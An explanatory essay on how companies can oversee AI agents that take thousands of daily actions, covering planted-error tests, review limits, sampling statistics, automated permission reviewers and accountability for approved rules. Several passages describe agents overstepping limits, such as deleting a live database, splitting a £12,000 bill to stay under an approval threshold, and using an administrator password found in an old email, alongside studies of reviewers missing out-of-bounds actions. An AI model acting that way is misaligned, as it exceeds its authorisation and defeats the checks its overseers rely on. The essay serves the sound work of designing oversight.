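The company also has to compare the share of planted errors a manager refuses with the share of ordinary requests they refuse. Suppose two managers each refuse 14% of planted errors, but one refuses 1% of ordinary requests and the other refuses 14%. The second manager can't tell planted errors from ordinary requests at all. The comparison is easy to make because 499 in 500 ordinary requests are harmless, so nearly every refusal of one is a mistake.

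Reading time can rule out a proper check if it is very short, but it can't confirm one. Comparing the times one manager spends on different requests is more informative. A manager who spends as long on a routine monthly bill as on a new bank account probably isn't judging risk.

It is less certain that planted errors also make people better at finding real ones, though some laboratory evidence suggests they can. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, the extra targets helped students find more of the genuine ones. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again. The practice seems to have made people more willing to report a target, which can also mean more false alarms. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors during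 training got better at spotting them later.

None of this evidence comes from approving agents' requests, and most of it comes from searching pictures. Results from airports also give reason not to rely on the method alone. American airports had used fake threat images for years when, in 2015, news reports revealed that undercover investigators had got banned items past security in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of those failures involved searches of people rather than bags, so this isn't a fair test of the images. But a screener who is good at recognising the pictures in a software library can still miss what a determined attacker brings.

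Managers could likewise learn to recognise the false payments the company plants, for example because they always come from suppliers nobody has heard of. Their measured catch rate would then rise while their real catch rate stayed the same. The company can guard against this by basing the false payments closely on past frauds, changing them often, and checking the measured catch rate against losses that auditors find later.

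Planting errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. Each manager's 2,000 daily requests include four harmful ones on average, so five planted errors more than double the number of bad requests. If people look harder when targets are more common, a company that plants errors for a month and then stops will measure a somewhat higher rate than managers achieve afterward. A company that keeps planting errors will keep any improvement they bring.

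### How many actions one person may approve

If a proper check takes three minutes, no manager can meet these conditions for 2,000 actions a day. This could mean that the conditions are unrealistic, or that they limit how much one person may approve. On the second interpretation, a manager with six hours a day for checks could approve at most 120 actions.

Medical screening already has limits of this kind. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some American laboratories had technicians examine cervical smears so fast that they missed cancers. Congress responded with a law in 1988, and the regulations under it allow one technician to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which works out to nearly five minutes a slide. The rules also require technicians to take regular tests on slides whose diagnosis is known.

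The company would need fifty managers to review its 6,000 actions under this limit, which could cancel out what it saves by using agents. But the limit applies only to actions that the company wants to describe as checked by a person. It can let small payments through unread, as long as it doesn't log them as reviewed. A £50 refund may also need far less than three minutes of review, since Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree.

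Another objection is that limiting a manager to 120 reviews a day wouldn't be enough. If one action in 500 were harmful, the manager would see one about every four days and could easily stop expecting any. The radiologists missed 30% of planted cancers even without a 10.8-second limit. But the limit on reviews does make planted errors work better. Five a day would be 0.25% of 2,000 requests but about 4% of 120, which is frequent enough to give a manager a reason to keep looking.

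Companies could also evade a limit on approvals by bundling actions. If an agent groups fifty payments into each request, 6,000 payments need only 120 approvals, but managers have no more time to check each payment. The limit therefore has to count actions with an outside effect, or the hours needed to check them, rather than approvals.

Any single number would be somewhat arbitrary. The federal judge who ruled that four seconds was too little for a lawyer reviewing a debt lawsuit didn't say how much would be enough, and no length of time would suit every kind of payment. The laboratory rules treat 100 slides as a ceiling, below which a supervisor sets each technician's limit based on performance and reviews it at least every six months. A company could set its managers' limits the same way, using their results on planted errors. Before letting one person approve 2,000 actions a day, it would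 have to show that this person still noticed the false ones.

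## Approving rules and samples in place of single actions

The three managers can properly check only 360 of the 6,000 daily actions, but the company can choose which ones they check and how to control the rest. It can set limits before the agents start work, have managers approve only irreversible or costly actions, inspect a random sample, or give the routine checking to another AI model. Each option replaces thousands of small approvals with a few decisions about how the agents work.

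### Limits set in advance

A limit protects a company best when the agent cannot break it. PocketOS's written safety rules didn't stop its coding agent from deleting the live database. Payment software can reject any transfer above £5,000 even if the agent ignores its instructions and no manager notices.

According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a firm needs this kind of limit to prevent harms that are irreversible and bigger than it can tolerate, because discovering them afterwards isn't enough. The firm can withhold a permission from the agent or send the action through a separate process that involves no agent. In the invented company, agents could draft a change to a supplier's bank details but not save it. An employee would phone the supplier and then enter the new details.

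Anthropic has built something similar into Claude Code. Its automated reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders. Users who want to take one of these actions have to turn the reviewer off or run the command themselves.

A limit on single actions can still let small ones add up. Under a £5,000 limit, an agent could make a hundred payments of £4,900 to the same fraudster. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which is about military AI agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for this problem. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). When the total reaches a set amount, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue. A finance department could cap each day's payments to newly added accounts at £20,000, which would stop the fraud after four payments.

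People often set limits too loosely. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules let it run any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. Claude Code now ignores these broad rules while its automated reviewer is on. A finance manager who is tired of requests could make the same mistake by raising the limit from £5,000 to £50,000.

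People also leave out limits that seem too obvious to mention. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 kinds of routine task, such as deleting old files, and varied how clearly the instructions specified the action and its target. In runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Hints that a mistake would affect shared or live systems barely made them more cautious. The results show that agents seldom compensate when somebody forgets to state a limit. Because the instructions were deliberately vague, the figures don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

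### Individual approval for irreversible or costly actions

Suppose 120 of the company's 6,000 daily actions are irreversible. Checking each for three minutes takes six of the managers' 18 hours. If irreversible actions are as likely to be harmful as the rest, about one harmful action appears among the 120 every four days, and even perfect checks would stop only 2% of all harmful actions.

The checks can still be worthwhile because those few actions can lose the company so much money. If a harmful irreversible action loses it £40,000 on average and any other harmful action loses it £200, the 120 account for about £9,600 of an expected daily loss of £12,000. Six hours of checking at £60 an hour costs £360. Checking only those 120, which are 2% of the agents' actions, could therefore prevent up to 80% of the company's losses.

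The share of irreversible actions may be even smaller elsewhere. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half were in software engineering, though, and an AI model classified the actions with limited information about what happened next. The sample probably includes many harmless steps, such as looking something up, that would never need a manager's approval.

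In finance, the share could be much larger. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading records to creating other agents, and treats every movement of funds as irreversible. If half of the company's 6,000 actions were payments, checking them all would take 150 hours a day. The company would have to narrow the category, perhaps to large payments and payments to new accounts.

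Reversibility alone can also lead managers to review the wrong actions. Anyone can undo a change to a supplier's bank details in a minute, but if the change is fraudulent and nobody catches it before the next payment, the money goes to a fraudster. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, but adds four others: how bad a mistake would be, whether a competent person has time to review the action, whether anything independent of the agent can verify it, and whether an attacker could influence it. A change of bank details requested by email does badly on the last criterion, because an attacker could have sent the email. A £300 payment to a supplier's long-established account is irreversible but does well on most of the other criteria.

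Even careful people disagree about what can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) call an action fully reversible only if someone has a complete record of how things were before, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They rated 536 software tools that agents can use, and their ratings differed from those derived from the tools' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Sufi later reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help and agreed with only 75. When he disagreed, he usually thought the action was harder to undo than the original rating suggested.

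Undoing an action can cause new damage. In one test, deleting a database table that an agent had created returned the database to its earlier state, but also erased a row that somebody had added in the meantime. If an agent makes ledger entries on Monday and a finance manager reverses them on Friday, corrections a colleague made on Wednesday may disappear too. A company that relies on being able to reverse a type of action should therefore test the reversal before it lets agents take that action unsupervised.

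### What a random sample can show

The managers have 12 hours left after checking the irreversible actions, enough for 240 more checks. If they choose these at random from the other 5,880 actions, they will find only about 4% of the harmful ones. A random sample is mainly useful for estimating how many harmful actions there are.

If a share p of all actions is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen actions are all harmless is

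(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the managers check 300 actions and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all actions are harmful. If 1% were harmful, a sample of that size would be clean only about 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives the approximate upper limit.

| Random checks, all clean | Time needed | Share of harmful actions that the sample rules out, with 95% confidence | Chance of a clean sample if 0.2% are harmful |
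|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 hours | 5% or more | 89% |
| 300 | 15 hours | 1% or more | 55% |
| 1,500 | 75 hours | 0.2% or more | 5% |
| 3,000 | 150 hours | 0.1% or more | 0.2% |

A clean sample of 300 actions is weaker evidence than it sounds. The company's agents take 12 harmful actions every day, yet the sample would be clean about 55% of the time. A clean sample can barely rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 60 harmful actions a day, five times the real number. A director who saw the result might well decide that the agents needed less supervision.

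Showing that fewer than 0.2% of actions are harmful takes about 1,500 checks that find no harmful actions, or just over six days of the managers' remaining time. This company would almost certainly fail the test, because its true rate is 0.2% and a sample of 1,500 would contain three harmful actions on average. Only a company with a true rate considerably below 0.2% can expect to pass.

Sampling works better as a running measurement. Over 20 working days, the managers would check 4,800 actions and find about ten harmful ones, which would put the true rate between about 0.1% and 0.4%. They would also quickly notice a rise in the rate. If a software update raised it to 2%, a single day's sample of 240 would contain at least one harmful action 99% of the time, and about five on average.

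All these figures assume that managers recognise a harmful action when they check it. If they notice only half of the harmful actions, a clean sample of 300 shows only that fewer than about 2% of actions are harmful. The company can estimate how many they miss by planting errors in the sample. The money has usually gone by the time anyone checks, so sampling may be the best way to learn about duplicate payments, but it's a poor way to prevent a mistake that would be unacceptable even once.

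### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can look at all 6,000 actions. In a test Anthropic ran with 1,053 people, its automated reviewer, called auto mode, caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the people did. However, a test with planted commands in an artificial task is only one kind of evidence.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

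The comparison favours the automated reviewer but isn't conclusive, since users mostly chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flagged, which Anthropic's account doesn't include. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

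Outside testing improved the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones had got through. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks Anthropic had not seen, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies only to these attacks, not to ordinary use.

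Results are much worse when it's unclear what the user has authorised. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits weren't. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user should have wanted. Over a third of the agent's changes were file edits, which the reviewer didn't check. Ji and colleagues stress that their deliberately difficult test doesn't contradict Anthropic's lower figure for ordinary use.

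A follow-up study helps explain these failures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-bounds actions. But 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the user's request or in anything the agent had found. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files. The benchmark counted only the user's own files as in bounds, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer about that limit.

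Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-bounds actions approved, original request | Out-of-bounds actions approved, rules added | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
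| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rules helped more than using a stronger model to review actions. With a stronger reviewer, Codex and Qwen Code missed as many out-of-bounds actions as before. Claude Code missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model often refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. As a result, it also blocked many more harmless actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in their instructions, none proposed an out-of-bounds action in 384 runs.

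The rules in this experiment came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct. A finance manager has no such source and will forget some rules. The reviewers also needed to see the right facts. A command to cancel job 4821, for example, doesn't show whose job it is. Even with the rules stated, reviewers missed 60% of wrongful cancellations. That fell to 4% when they could also see what the agent had looked up earlier. Codex's reviewer sometimes identified an action as unauthorised but approved it anyway because the risk seemed moderate.

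Companies also have to handle the harmless actions that a reviewer blocks. If the invented company's reviewer blocked 2% of harmless actions and sent them to the managers, the managers would get about 120 a day, which would take six hours to check. Two of the products blocked about 30% of harmless actions during the original tasks. At that rate, the managers would get about 1,800 a day, which would take 90 hours.

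With the lower figure, the reviewer could also make the managers' job easier. If it caught 89% of harmful actions, as in the test with 1,053 people, about one in twelve of the actions it sent to managers would be harmful, compared with one in 500 before. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the managers should miss fewer of the harmful actions in this queue than they would in the full list. But they might trust whatever the reviewer let through, including the one or two harmful actions a day that it missed. Anthropic's advice to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes amounts to combining an automated reviewer with individual approval for those changes.

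### When software narrows the choice

An automated reviewer can also change how responsible people feel for the decisions left to them. In the experiment *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten dangerous situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions. For some participants, an AI system had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

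People who could select only one action felt less morally responsible for a crash than people who could choose from two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. But people with a single option didn't hold the system's developer any more responsible than the others did.

Decisions improved only when the system left participants one action. Participants with two options did no better than those with six, although the system had removed four bad choices. They could always reject every action but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone.

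If this carries over to approvals, an automated reviewer that settles nearly everything may prevent more harm, but managers will feel, with some justification, that the decisions aren't theirs. Leaving them a second option might make the decisions feel like theirs without improving them, and a company could exploit that by offering choices that don't matter. The experiment measured how people with little experience of drones felt about a simulated crash. It can't show who was responsible, or whether managers who feel less responsible check less carefully.

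### Autonomy that agents earn

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include researchers, AI companies and government institutes from 13 countries, recommends "graduated autonomy". Under this approach, people make decisions at defined points that depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. A company can require fewer approvals as its agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

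Many users already do something like this informally. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. But their trust came from familiarity, and probably few had measured how often the agent was wrong.

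Agents can earn autonomy fairly quickly for common actions, but not for rare ones, which may include the most dangerous. Suppose a company will stop checking a type of payment once it is 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% are harmful. It needs to check 3,000 payments if none turns out to be harmful, or about 4,750 if one does. Managers who already check 120 of these payments a day would reach 3,000 clean checks in 25 working days. For an action agents take only twice a month, such as moving money between the company's own banks, it would take 125 years.

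The evidence also goes out of date. The Singapore Consensus warns that an agent may drift from the behaviour a company approved as it builds up memories and takes in new information. Replacing the agent's underlying model is a bigger change, and AI companies release new models several times a year. A company that removes a check after 3,000 good payments should at least sample heavily again after an update and be ready to bring the check back.

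### Who answers for a rule

A manager who approves a rule may never see the actions that follow from it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that such a manager can still oversee an agent properly and must answer for what it does.

On their account, oversight starts before the agent acts. The person in charge sets out what the agent is for, what it may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a human. Afterwards, that person inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose AI secretary declines meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week most of them fall on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Nobody approving the refusals one at a time could have seen this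 pattern. Finance agents that query every untidy invoice might similarly pay the smallest suppliers last.

When harm occurs, the person in charge has what Baum and colleagues call "strict moral answerability", which means they owe the people affected an explanation even if they did nothing wrong. Blame is appropriate only if they can neither justify what they did nor offer a good excuse. The research leader's students, for example, can ask why they lost their meetings. The leader might reply that no one could have foreseen the pattern and that the instructions have now changed.

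The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to this kind of view because he thinks people can't answer for a harm they had no opportunity to recognise. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier opportunity, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm. Their view resembles tracing, but it doesn't require the earlier choice to have been a bad one.

They distinguish who has to answer for harm from who is at fault. If the instructions were reasonable and harm happened anyway, the person in charge has to answer for it but isn't to blame. That person can be blamed for writing careless instructions or never inspecting the results. If the agent failed to follow reasonable instructions because of how it was built, its provider has to answer. Two parties can be fully answerable for the same harm, because one's duty to explain doesn't reduce the other's.

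Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person in charge of one or more agents. They leave out cases where several people share the job or an organisation is in charge, and both are true of the company with three finance managers and a director. They also admit that written instructions and inspection records can end up satisfying a regulator without changing what the agents do. They advise companies that can't yet oversee a high-risk agent in this way to wait before using it.

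### Actions nobody foresaw

Approving a rule doesn't necessarily make a manager responsible for every action taken under it. Suppose a manager approves a rule that agents may pay any bill under £5,000 that matches a purchase order. Three unexpected outcomes show how much the manager would have to answer for if approval did carry that responsibility.

An agent has to pay a bill for £12,000. To avoid waiting for approval, it splits the order and the bill into three parts of £4,000 and pays each one. Every payment fits the wording of the rule. The manager didn't intend this, but should have anticipated it, because employees have long split purchases to stay below approval limits. The manager has to answer for the payments and deserves some blame for the rule.

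Another agent can't pay a bill because the supplier's record is incomplete. It finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to change the record. The rule the manager approved covers payments, not this change, so the approval doesn't make the manager responsible for it. Crane at PocketOS likewise never approved the deletion of a database. The people who left the password where the agent could find it, and the company that built an agent that would use it, are more answerable.

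In the last case, an agent pays a genuine bill an hour after a court has frozen the supplier's assets. The payment fits both the wording and the purpose of the rule, and nobody at the company could have known about the court order. If Baum and colleagues are right, the manager is not to blame but still owes an explanation. This seems reasonable for one payment. In explaining it, the manager may also discover that the agents should check a register of court orders.

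It's less clear that anyone can owe an explanation for everything. If the rule covers 3,000 payments a day and one in 500 is harmful, there will be six harmful payments every working day, or about 1,320 in a year of 220 working days. A manager can't investigate and explain six harms a day while doing another job. The manager can explain the rule: why the limit was £5,000, what evidence supported it, how often it went wrong, and why that was acceptable. The company would have to give the individual explanations and put the mistakes right.

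A manager can explain a rule only if they understood it when they approved it. A manager who looks at a forty-page policy from the engineers for ten seconds and signs it has given a token approval, with much larger consequences than approving any single payment. A rule for 660,000 payments deserves days of work. The manager should see how it would have handled last year's payments, including the known frauds, and should be able to send it back.

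### Rules nobody revisits

Rules also outlast the circumstances in which people approve them. Suppose the manager approved the £5,000 rule in January, when agents made 50 payments a day, and changed jobs in June. By December the agents make 3,000 a day, and fraudsters have learned to send bills for £4,900. Nobody has looked at the rule since January, and the log still lists the former manager as the person who approved it.

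The former manager can answer for what was reasonable in January, but it would be unfair to expect them to answer for December's losses, because they can no longer change the rule and may not know what has happened to it. Baum and colleagues hold that the duty to oversee the agents comes from a person's role. That duty would therefore pass to the new manager, who is at fault if they know about the rule and never inspect its results.

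That works only if somebody has told the new manager about the rule. A company can easily accumulate hundreds of such rules, some approved by people who have left and for agents that have since changed. When nobody inherits a rule, the finance director should answer for it, because the director assigns responsibility. In deciding who should explain a loss, the name on the approval then matters less than who could change the rule when the harm occurred and whether they knew, or should have known, that it was theirs.

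A company can make this easier to settle by giving every rule an owner and an expiry date. The £5,000 rule might lapse after three months, or as soon as the agents switch to a new model or start making twice as many payments. If nobody renews it, the payments go back to individual approval, and the queue grows until people complain about the delay. Without an expiry date, a neglected rule would keep approving payments unnoticed. Owners can also start renewing rules out of habit, so they should have to attach the latest sampling results and say what has changed since the last renewal.
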